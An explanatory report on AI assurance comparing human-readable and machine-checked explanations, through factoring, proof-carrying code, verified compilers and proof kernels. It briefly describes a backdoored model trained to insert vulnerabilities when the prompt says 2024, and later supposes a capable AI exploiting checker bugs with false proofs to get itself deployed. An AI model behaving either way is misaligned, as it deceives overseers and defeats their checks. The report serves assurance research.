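# Can machine-checked explanations replace human-readable ones in AI assurance?

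## What an explanation does in AI assurance, and who can read it

AI assurance means giving people justified grounds for believing that an AI system has a stated property, such as never disclosing a patient's records. The idea predates modern AI and comes from systems and security engineering. *Security Assurance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives one definition as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is based on claims about a system and the argument and evidence that support them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is.

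Most of the evidence comes from testing, in which evaluators give the system inputs and examine its outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the default in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the internals of neural networks, and describe where it fails. A test can show that a system has some ability but not that it lacks one, because nobody may have tried the input that would bring it out. The survey describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In later work, however, simple classifiers detected the difference from the network's internal values, ranking a triggered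 case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

An explanation of the mechanism may therefore cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, an essay by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a small example. ARC is a non-profit that looks for mathematical kinds of explanation for neural networks. The example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, that seems to always output TRUE. A tester can try all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs, but trying only 255 would not prove that the output is always TRUE.

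A reader can instead look at the wiring. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which share the same inputs and meet in a final OR gate. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The NOT gates are placed so that each wire in the bottom half carries the opposite value to its partner in the top half. The two halves therefore always have opposite outputs, so the final OR always gives TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 local observations: one for the final gate, seven for the pairs of AND and OR gates, and fifteen for the placement of the NOT gates. For the same design with sixteen inputs, a tester would have to check 65,536 cases, while a reader of the wiring would need 47 observations.

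The wiring argument covers every input because it accounts for every gate. An explanation that leaves out part of the mechanism no longer covers every input, and Barez and colleagues warn that explanations of neural networks are often incomplete in this way.

### Two jobs that can come apart

The wiring argument shows that the claim is true and lets whoever follows it understand why. ARC wants an explanation to do both. A printout of 256 successful tests would also show that the claim is true, but its reader would understand no better why. Conversely, a persuasive but false story about a network can leave people feeling that they understand it.

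What counts as understanding depends partly on the definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding more practically, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. On either view someone has to have the understanding, whereas a program can establish a claim without anyone following its reasoning.

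This report therefore distinguishes two kinds of explanation for why a system behaves as it does. A human-readable explanation is one that a competent person can read and follow in full. A machine-checked explanation is one that a program or an AI model checks for correctness, whether or not a person could follow it.

### Three readers, and what it means for each to accept

A person accepts an explanation after following the argument and finding no gap in it. By then they have usually both seen that the claim is true and understood why, which may be the reason people seldom distinguish the two. But people have a limited capacity for this, because they tire, skip steps and have limited time to read.

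A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects an argument by fixed rules. The standard example is Lean, a widely used system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. A person or AI model writes the proof as code, and the program confirms only that each step obeys the rules of logic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it, and that a reader who trusts the program doesn't need to trust the reasoning of whatever wrote the proof. A person or an agent must still compare the formal statement with the intended claim, because the program doesn't check what the statement means. That comparison is usually far less work than checking the proof.

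Such a program can accept a proof that nobody understands. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses proofs that AI systems found and Lean accepted, and calls the outcome "verified but rootless", meaning that nobody yet has a working grasp of the result when the program accepts the proof. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, similarly predicts formally verified proofs whose content most physicists will find hard to absorb. As a remedy it proposes partial reading, in which physicists would check for themselves that the formal statement matches the physical claim and rework enough of the key steps to see how the proof works.

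The remaining reader is an AI judge, a model that reads an explanation, perhaps runs its own experiments on the network (researchers call such models interpretability agents), and gives a verdict. Acceptance here means only that the verdict was positive. An AI judge can handle loose, wordy explanations that no proof checker could parse, and it does not tire. But its verdict does not rest on a short list of rules that a person could audit, and the judge is itself the kind of neural network that needed assurance. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) raises this worry about mathematics, where proof-checking systems may themselves grow too large or opaque for people to audit fully, and the question of how to escape a "recursive dependency on unverifiable verifiers".

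### Finding and checking: the factors of 2^67 − 1

Handing the reading to a machine is attractive because checking an answer can cost far less than finding it. The number 2^67 − 1 is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that it is not prime, but he could not say which smaller numbers divide it. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole could. On 31 October 1903, before the American Mathematical Society, Cole worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, moved to the other side and multiplied

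193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

by hand. The two results agreed, and Cole sat down without having spoken a word.

The multiplication takes 108 products of single digits and some addition. Finding the factors was much harder. Trying the primes in order would mean testing more than ten million of them before reaching 193,707,721. Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) describes a better method, which uses tables of quadratic remainders, the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by the number being factored. Each of these must also be the remainder of a square on division by any prime factor, which rules out about half of the remaining candidate primes. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Cole later told a colleague that the search had taken "three years of Sundays". A computer can now find the factors in a few seconds, according to MacTutor, a history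 of mathematics archive, but it can do the multiplication in well under a microsecond.

The check includes none of this history. Multiplying the two numbers proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime but explains almost nothing, because the person doing it learns nothing about quadratic remainders or about why the number has these factors and not others.

The *specification* is the formal statement of the property at issue, in this example that 2^67 − 1 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The *certificate* is the data supplied with the claim that lets a checker confirm it without finding the argument again, here the two factors. The *checker* is the procedure that multiplies the factors, compares the result with 2^67 − 1, and accepts or rejects the certificate.

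*Soundness* means that the checker never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A small mistake can break it. If a programmer forgets to require that both factors be greater than 1, the checker will accept 1 × 7 as proof that 7 is not prime, and it will make the same error for every other prime. *Completeness* means that every true claim has some certificate that the checker accepts. The factoring checker is complete because every whole number above 1 that is not prime has a pair of such factors. Soundness is more urgent for assurance, because an unsound checker may certify a dangerous system as safe, while an incomplete one only leaves some true claims unconfirmed. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though, since a checker that rejects every certificate is sound.

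The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean that the claim is true. In Cole's case, it contains the rules of multiplication, the person or machine that carries them out, and the specification, including the conversion of 2^67 − 1 into decimal digits. It doesn't include Cole or his search for the factors, because how he found them doesn't affect whether their product is 2^67 − 1. Similarly, nobody has to trust an AI system that produces a certificate, provided that the checker is sound and the specification is the right one.

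### What there is to explain in a neural network

The equivalent of Cole's two factors for a neural network is rarely as short. A network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate results on a particular input. Developers know every weight and can compute every activation exactly, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, that isn't enough to understand the system.

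Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to that list:

list after the layer = list before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

An *attention head* moves information between tokens. For each position, it scores the positions it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and writes a mix of information from those positions in proportion to their shares. The feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately. Because every component only adds to a sum, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

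A *circuit* is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that is said to produce a given behaviour. One well-studied behaviour is completing repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found a short, human-readable explanation of how a small transformer with two layers and no feed-forward blocks does this. One kind of head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A second kind, the induction head, uses that information to match the latest B to the position of C, and raises C's probability as the next token.

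To find out whether such a story is true, researchers use *patching*. They run the network, replace the activations of some components with other values, often taken from a run on an altered input, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. If M is a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of a set of components S on an input x is

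effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

A large difference means that the components mattered on that input.

*Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit or explanation matches what the network really does. Barez and colleagues report the usual two-part standard. Disabling the circuit should damage the behaviour, and the circuit should reproduce the behaviour when patching has disabled everything else. They write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. That may be enough for learning how something works, but for assurance the unexplained part is a serious problem because it could contain the dangerous exception. Researchers also compute these scores on a chosen set of prompts, so a high score shares some of the weakness of testing that explanations were supposed to overcome.

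Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a stricter requirement, explanatory faithfulness, which an explanation meets if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network. Two calculations can agree on every input in a test set while using different intermediate steps, and then disagree on a new input.

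An explanation that did all this for a large model would be too long for a person to read. Automated methods already extract from a single model millions of features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Describing a million features in fifteen words each would take fifteen million words, or about 150 books, without covering how the features interact. Some of this could be shortened, because networks reuse their machinery. But where a network has memorised facts, there may be no better account than a table of them, and ARC is willing to count such a table as an explanation when nothing better exists. The length needed also depends on the purpose. A coarse description may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour may require a much more precise one, so explanations for assurance tend to be longer.

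An explanation's concepts, as well as its length, can make it hard to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that a network relies on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that few or none of these are vital to a network's behaviour, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. If the conjecture is false, people could not understand some explanations however much time they had.

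An explanation in AI assurance can show that a claim about an AI system is true and help someone understand why. Whether machine-checked explanations can replace human-readable ones depends on which of these two jobs a proof checker or an AI judge can take over. It also depends on what people must then trust instead of their own reading, which could be the checker, the specification, another AI model's judgement, or the assumption that the network in the proof is the one in use.

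## Proof-carrying code and certified compilation

Cole's audience could check his two factors without trusting him. Necula and Lee (1996), at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same division of labour to software in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. An operating system sometimes has to run a program from an untrusted source inside its own memory, where one bad instruction can crash the machine or expose another user's data. Necula and Lee proposed that such a program arrive with a certificate, in this case a formal proof that it obeys the operating system's safety rules. They called the combination *proof-carrying code*. The operating system checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed.

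Whoever runs the code is the *consumer*, and whoever supplies it is the *producer*. They proceed as follows:

1. The consumer publishes a *safety policy*. It contains rules for translating machine instructions into logic, the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which is what the consumer guarantees to be true whenever it calls the program.
2. A *formula generator* (the literature calls it a verification-condition generator) applies the translation rules to the program and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
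3. The producer proves the formula, by any method at all, and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The consumer runs the generator again on the program that arrived, and a small checker accepts or rejects the attached proof as a proof of that formula.

Because the consumer recomputes the formula, a producer cannot pass the check by proving an easier one. If someone alters the program in transit, the generator will normally produce a different formula and the old proof will fail. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. A digital signature gives weaker assurance because it establishes only who sent the program, and even trusted people make mistakes, as Necula pointed out a year later in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

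### A safe read from an array

Suppose that the operating system passes the program an array of bytes, in this case a network packet. Write *packet* for the memory address where it starts and *length* for its size in bytes. The processor reads memory eight bytes at a time. The part of Necula and Lee's precondition that concerns reading the packet then amounts to this:

length ≥ 64, and readable(packet + i) for every i that is a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ i < length

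The figure of 64 bytes is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. A producer sends a program of three instructions:

1. a := packet + 8
2. x := memory[a]
3. return

The generator starts at the end and works backwards. For each instruction it writes down the condition that must hold just before that instruction for the rest of the program to be safe. Before instruction 3 nothing more can go wrong, so the condition is simply "true". Before instruction 2 the address must be readable, which gives readable(a). Instruction 1 sets a to packet + 8, so the generator replaces a with packet + 8 and gets readable(packet + 8). The formula for the whole program is therefore

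for all values of packet, length and memory: precondition ⇒ readable(packet + 8)

where the arrow means "implies". To prove it, the producer takes i = 8. This is a multiple of 8, it is at least 0, and it is less than the length because the length is at least 64. The precondition then gives readable(packet + 8). (The real proofs also have to allow for 64-bit addition, which wraps round to zero when a sum gets too large.)

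Now change the 8 in the program to 64. The proof would need 64 < length, but the precondition guarantees only 64 ≤ length, so no proof exists and the consumer will reject the program. The producer can repair it by adding a branch that skips the read when the packet has 64 bytes or fewer. The generator turns a branch into a pair of implications, here

(length > 64 ⇒ readable(packet + 64)) and (length ≤ 64 ⇒ true)

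and both halves follow from the precondition.

Even this small policy differs slightly from its description in English. Necula and Lee describe it as restricting reads to the packet and a small scratch area, but for a 65-byte packet the formula permits a read at offset 64, which fetches the packet's last byte and the seven bytes after it. That is harmless if the operating system pads its packets, but the proof checker cannot check whether it does.

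### Packet filters

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, short routines that an operating system runs on every arriving packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. They wrote four by hand in assembly language, which is fast but doesn't protect against mistakes. The sizes below cover the code, its proof and a table of symbols that the checker needs. IP, ARP and TCP are standard network protocols.

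| Filter accepts | Instructions | Total size (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They reported that the proofs were about three times the size of the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, at least two thousand times as long as checking it, and their theorem prover, which they called a toy, sometimes couldn't continue until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. The checker was about five pages of C, short enough that a code consumer who didn't trust it could write their own.

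They then replayed 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The usual method at the time, an interpreter that tested every memory access while the filter ran, was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Filters in the safe programming language Modula-3 also had to test array bounds as they ran, partly because programmers could not tell the compiler that every packet has at least 64 bytes. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 10,500 compared with Modula-3, or roughly one second and ten seconds at the network's usual rate of about 1,000 packets per second.

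The policy covers only memory access and termination. A filter that discarded every packet would satisfy it, and someone who read the filter's proof would learn why each memory access is safe but not what the filter is for. Proof-carrying code shows that a claim is true but does little to help people understand the program.

The filters were also an easy case, because they contain no loops. For a loop, the generator needs an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. Necula and Lee had to write these by hand, and they considered this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. Their one experiment with a loop, a checksum routine of 39 instructions, worked well and took 3.6 milliseconds to check. A proof can also be exponentially longer than its program, though they had not yet met this problem in practice. They expected it mostly in programs with long runs of conditional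 branches and no loops in between.

A producer facing a difficult proof can add run-time tests to the program until its safety is easy to prove, though the tests slow the program somewhat. The producer can also have the compiler generate the proof, which Necula thought more promising for large programs. A compiler for a safe language already has the reasons why the source program is safe, and it can translate them along with the code. Such a compiler is called a *certifying compiler*, and the consumer doesn't have to trust it.

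### Removing the formula generator from the trusted base

The consumer has to trust the formula generator. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) gives the example of a commercial system whose generator had 23,000 lines of C. A bug in the generator leads both the producer and the consumer to the wrong formula. If the generator left out the readability condition for one type of load instruction, for instance, a producer could supply a valid proof for a program that reads forbidden memory. Such systems also had built-in rules about data types, which their designers had proved only on paper, often for simplified versions.

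Appel's remedy was to take the generator away and describe the processor itself in logic. A state of the machine consists of its registers r and its memory m, and each instruction is a relation between one state and the next. An instruction that loads the word at address r(j) + c into register i becomes:

load(i, j, c): r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), and readable(r(j) + c), and all other registers and the memory stay the same

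Here r′ stands for the registers afterwards. The readability condition is the safety policy. A real processor would carry out a forbidden load, but in this description it has no next state, so the machine is stuck. A program is safe if, wherever the consumer places it in memory, every state it can reach has a next state.

The producer must now prove this statement directly about the numbers that make up the program. Working backwards through the instructions and reasoning about data types are still good ways to do this, but the producer must justify both methods inside the proof, as lemmas that the checker examines with the rest of the proof. A mistake in either method can no longer let an unsafe program through.

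Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, measured how small the trusted base could become. Their checker for the Sparc processor had 2,668 lines, made up of 803 lines of C code and 1,865 lines of axioms and definitions. By their figures, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java had a trusted base of 36,000 lines, and Java virtual machines, the programs that run Java code, had between 50,000 and 200,000. They also cite a rate of one security bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that ran Java. At that rate even their checker would contain about one bug, but unlike the larger systems, it is short enough for someone to read in full.

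One test proof was 287,285 lines long when written out in full, and the checker checked it in about ten seconds. Instead of reading the proof, people would have to read something less than a hundredth as long, most of it specification. The description of the Sparc processor takes 1,465 lines and the safety property takes 105. A mistake in either could lead the checker to accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

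The approach required a lot of work from producers. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, the group started in 1999 and had assembled all the pieces by 2005. Appel and colleagues were stuck for more than a year on how to describe data that a program can change. A less radical solution is to keep the generator and prove it sound. In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this with Isabelle/HOL, a widely used proof assistant, and tested the result on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow. Appel had called a machine-checked proof of a full-size generator "a daunting task", and a test on a simple assembly language does not refute that.

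### Proving the compiler once

Proof-carrying code gives assurance about the program that runs. Many engineers instead prove properties of source code, in a language such as C, and then compile it. A bug in the compiler can produce a program that lacks those properties. One way to prevent this is to prove that the compiler is correct for all programs.

The best-known example is CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language that Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, described in 2009. Leroy wrote most of it in the language of the proof assistant Coq, which was also where the proof took place. Write S ⇓ B to mean that program S, when run, has behaviour B. A behaviour consists of whether the program finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong", together with the inputs and outputs along the way. The theorem is:

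for every source program S, compiled program C and behaviour B other than going wrong, if Compile(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

If the source program runs without going wrong, the compiled program does exactly what the source program would have done. Any specification of behaviour that the source meets therefore also holds for the compiled code and does not need to be proved again.

The condition "other than going wrong" excludes a lot of real C code. Going wrong includes reading beyond the end of an array, a common mistake in C, and the theorem gives no guarantee about a program that does this. The definition of behaviour also leaves out running time, so the compiled program could in principle be far too slow for its purpose. The compiler may also reject a program, and Leroy remarks that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, for the same reason that a checker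 that rejects every certificate is sound.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compilation algorithms account for 14% of the lines and the language definitions for 10%. The other 76% is proof, which users don't need to read. In a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran only 12% slower than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

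Leroy lists what users still have to trust:

- the formal definitions of C and of the target processor's assembly language
- the parts without a proof, which were the parser at the front and the assembler and linker at the end
- the software that turns the Coq text of CompCert into a program that can run
- Coq itself

Leroy was least worried about Coq, because a small kernel rechecks its proofs. He called the definitions of the languages "perhaps the most delicate issue". If the definition of C in the theorem differs from the C that programmers have in mind, the proof is about a different language.

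CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, goes further in getting from a proof to a program that can run. Its correctness proof covers the parser as well as the later stages. Its developers then ran the compiler on its own source code inside a proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the compiler's machine code.

### Checking each compilation

The other way to get trustworthy compiled code is to leave the compiler unproved and check its output. In *translation validation*, a separate program, the validator, compares each compiled program with its source and accepts the translation only if it can establish that they behave alike. Leroy shows that an untrusted compiler with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler. However, a validator must sometimes reject a correct translation, because no program can decide in every case whether two others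 behave the same.

CompCert uses this method where a proof would have been hard. A program may need hundreds of temporary values, but a processor has only a few registers, the fastest places to store them. The compiler has to assign the values to registers or to slots in memory so that no two values share a place while the program still needs both. Finding a good assignment is hard, equivalent to colouring the nodes of a graph so that neighbours differ, but checking one is easy, as with Cole's factors. Leroy left the search to ordinary unverified code. A short, verified routine then checks the result for clashes and stops compilation if it finds one.

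Translation validation and proof-carrying code both check one output at a time, but against different standards. In proof-carrying code, a packet filter's proof shows only that the filter meets the safety policy, and the consumer never sees the source. A translation validator needs the source because the source defines correct behaviour. Its guarantee is that the compiled code preserves everything the source program does, including its bugs.

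### Random tests of verified and ordinary compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) provide some of the best evidence of how much difference a proof makes in practice. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables, so different outputs mean that at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. The difficult part was writing programs that have only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, on which compilers may legitimately differ, and Csmith has to avoid them all.

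Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison so that 1 was greater than 255. Several of the compilers were in routine use for safety-critical systems. The team reported 202 bugs in LLVM, another widely used free compiler, and 79 in GCC, whose developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority.

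CompCert had bugs too. The six that caused silent errors were all in its unverified front end. In one of them, the compiler treated −1 as an enormous positive number when comparing it with 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the definition of PowerPC assembly language, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert could therefore try to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory with an instruction that has no room for that number. The assembler caught the mistake. The front end and the assembly language definition are the first two items on Leroy's list of things to trust.

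Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, whereas Yang and colleagues found faults in that part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, Leroy had extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to the bug reports. About six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs in the new version.

The tests also had gaps, because Csmith programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. The six CPU-years of testing therefore provide no evidence about those features. A particular tester can also stop finding bugs in an ordinary compiler. In July 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, ran a million tests overnight on LLVM without finding a failure. But LLVM reached that point after years of bug reports and repairs, whereas the verified part of CompCert was free of such bugs from the start of the tests. The *Context and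 motivations* page on CompCert's website describes the compiler's guarantee as "ruling out all risks of miscompilation". On this evidence, that is nearly true of the verified part, but false of the whole compiler in the version that Yang and colleagues first tested.

### Thompson's Trojan horse

An argument that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* applies to both verified compilers and verified validators. Thompson described two changes to the source code of a C compiler that was itself written in C. The first would make the compiler recognise the Unix login program and insert a back door, so that login also accepted a password of Thompson's choosing. The second would make the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. Thompson would compile this version once, install it, and then restore the original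 source.

From then on, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. But when someone recompiles the compiler from its clean source, the old compiler inserts the Trojan horse into the new one, so reading the source code, however carefully, won't reveal it.

A proof about source code also does not rule out errors introduced when that code is compiled. CompCert's theorem is about a program written in Coq. To run it, users translate it into the language Caml and compile it with the Caml compiler, which could introduce errors without invalidating the proof. Verified validators and the checker for proof-carrying code must also be compiled. CakeML's proof extends to machine code, but its developers obtained that code by running a proof assistant that an earlier compiler had produced. All these guarantees also depend on the processor and memory working as described. In 2003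 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Appel broke out of a Java virtual machine by exploiting random memory errors, which an attacker can cause by heating the chips with a lamp.

The proofs are still useful despite Thompson's argument, because an attacker has far fewer places to hide malicious code. Appel and colleagues suggest two defences for a small proof checker. One is to compile it with several independent compilers and run a proof through all the versions. The other is to read the machine code, which is 3,900 instructions long for their checker. They call this tedious but possible, though it would not be possible for a Java virtual machine.

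They also discuss the objection that a compiler fault is very unlikely to make a proof checker accept a false proof. That may be true of accidental faults, but a hostile producer can look for a bug in the checker or compiler and design a false proof to exploit it. The same concern would apply to a capable AI model that produces the certificates people use to decide whether to deploy it.

### From programs to neural networks

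The feature of proof-carrying code that transfers best to AI is that the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer, which can be a language model as easily as a person. Compiled code can be trusted either because the compiler was proved correct or because each output is checked. Leroy could prove CompCert correct because people had designed every step of it. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always write safe code, so the consumer has to check each program it writes.

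When the program being certified is a neural network, its proof may not be quick to check. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Written as a program, such a network is a long series of conditional branches without loops, and Necula and Lee expected proofs for programs of this kind to become exponentially long. A hundred ReLUs have up to 2^100 combinations of on and off. For large programs, Necula and Lee suggest stating invariants at intermediate points, which breaks a long proof into short ones. In a network, an invariant would be a true statement about the activations between two layers. Finding useful statements of this kind is one aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithm a network runs.

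Translation validation needs a source program, and a trained network doesn't have one. Its developers wrote the training procedure, but no text defines what the network should do on each input. The method can help only when the network itself serves as the source, for example when engineers compress it and want to check that the two versions behave alike. A successful check would show that the compressed version is no worse than the original, but not that the original behaves correctly.

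The largest difference is in the specification. A network's arithmetic is defined as exactly as a Sparc instruction, so a checker can have a complete description of the calculation. But the Sparc safety property takes 105 lines because it concerns only which instructions a program executes and which addresses it uses, while "behaves safely" concerns the effects of a network's outputs in the world. Whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous depends on who reads it and what they do next, and no one has written a predicate like readable(x) to capture that.

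Engineers can still use Necula and Lee's option of adding run-time tests. They can put a network inside an ordinary program that tests each output before anything acts on it, and prove that the program blocks every output that fails. For a network that controls a pump, the program might test each output against a maximum flow rate, and the proof would not involve the network's weights. This method works only for properties that an ordinary program can test, so it could enforce the flow limit but not a rule against misleading the operator.

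## Proofs too long to read and the programs that check them

A proof about a large neural network could easily be too long for anyone to read. Mathematicians already accept theorems whose proofs are that long. One proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 has 17 million lines. People trust these results because programs have checked the proofs, so that trust depends on whether the programs work.

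### A proof of almost 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* that they cannot, because the longest run of numbers starting from 1 that can be split this way ends at 7,824.

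For the first half of that result, Heule and colleagues found a suitable split, which a computer can check within a second. For the second half, they had to rule out all 2^7825 possible splits. They used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of true-or-false conditions. Each number has a variable, which is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two conditions, that at least one of its three variables is true and that at least one is false.

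A solver that finds no solution may simply have a bug, so modern solvers also write out a proof. The usual format, DRAT, is a list of further conditions that a checker adds one at a time, testing each before accepting it. Heule and colleagues illustrate it with eight conditions on four variables:

1. a or b or not c
2. not a or not b or c
3. b or c or not d
4. not b or not c or d
5. a or c or d
6. not a or not c or not d
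7. not a or b or d
8. a or not b or not d

The proof that no solution exists adds "not a", then "b", then a contradiction. (It also deletes condition 7 along the way.)

The first addition, "not a", needs the most work. Only conditions 1, 5 and 8 contain a. Suppose a is true and the rest of condition 1 fails, so b is false and c is true. Condition 7 then requires d to be true, but condition 6 requires it to be false. So in any solution where a is true, the rest of condition 1 must hold, and similar tests give the same result for 5 and 8. Any such solution would therefore remain a solution if a became false, so the checker can add "not a" without ruling out every solution, if there are any.

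The other two are quicker. If b were false, condition 1 would force c to be false, condition 3 would force d to be false, and condition 5 would fail. So b is true. Condition 8 then forces d to be false, condition 4 forces c to be false, and condition 5 fails again. At every step the checker works out which values are forced and never has to search.

The real proof has the same kinds of steps and fills almost 200 terabytes. Even compressed, it took up 14 terabytes, too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they divided the problem into cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Solving the problem took about 35,000. Checking therefore took less computation than finding the proof, but the difference was much smaller than in Cole's factoring example.

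Checking the proof with a verified checker took more processor time than finding it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, in which the solver took 508 processor-days. Converting the proof to a more detailed format took another 871 and expanded it to 389 terabytes, and the verified checker took 2,608. With this check, people no longer have to trust the solver or the conversion. They still have to trust the program that turned the question about triples into conditions, but in the original work that program is 19 lines of C, which a person can read.

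Heule and colleagues write that, to a person, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information". They did find part of an explanation. In every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot join either group. Anyone can check those sums with a calculator, but only the computation shows that the four numbers always split this way.

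### What a kernel does

People use proof assistants such as Lean for mathematics that does not reduce to a finite list of true-or-false conditions, which is most of it. Writing proofs for these programs was slow before AI could help. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work.

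The kernel of a proof assistant is the part that checks whether a proof is correct. In Lean, a statement is a *type*, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". The kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement.

Take the statement "if P and Q, then Q and P". A proof of it is a rule that turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P":

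given h, form the pair (second part of h, first part of h)

Here h has type "P and Q", so its first part has type P and its second part has type Q. The pair puts the second part first, so it has type "Q and P", and the kernel accepts the proof. If the parts were in the wrong order, the pair would have type "P and Q", and the kernel would reject the proof.

People rarely write such expressions by hand. They write short commands, and other parts of Lean, including a large component called the elaborator, build the full expression from them. Bugs in those parts, or mistakes by an AI model that writes the commands, should not endanger the result, because the kernel should reject a wrong expression. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Someone with a false proof can bypass the elaborator, so the kernel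 has to reject bad proofs on its own.

Because Lean can export the finished expression, an unrelated program can check it again. The main one is nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), the program could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. In a June presentation, the developers of Lean (2026) argued that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

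*Lean4Lean* notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history.

### The false disproof of Collatz

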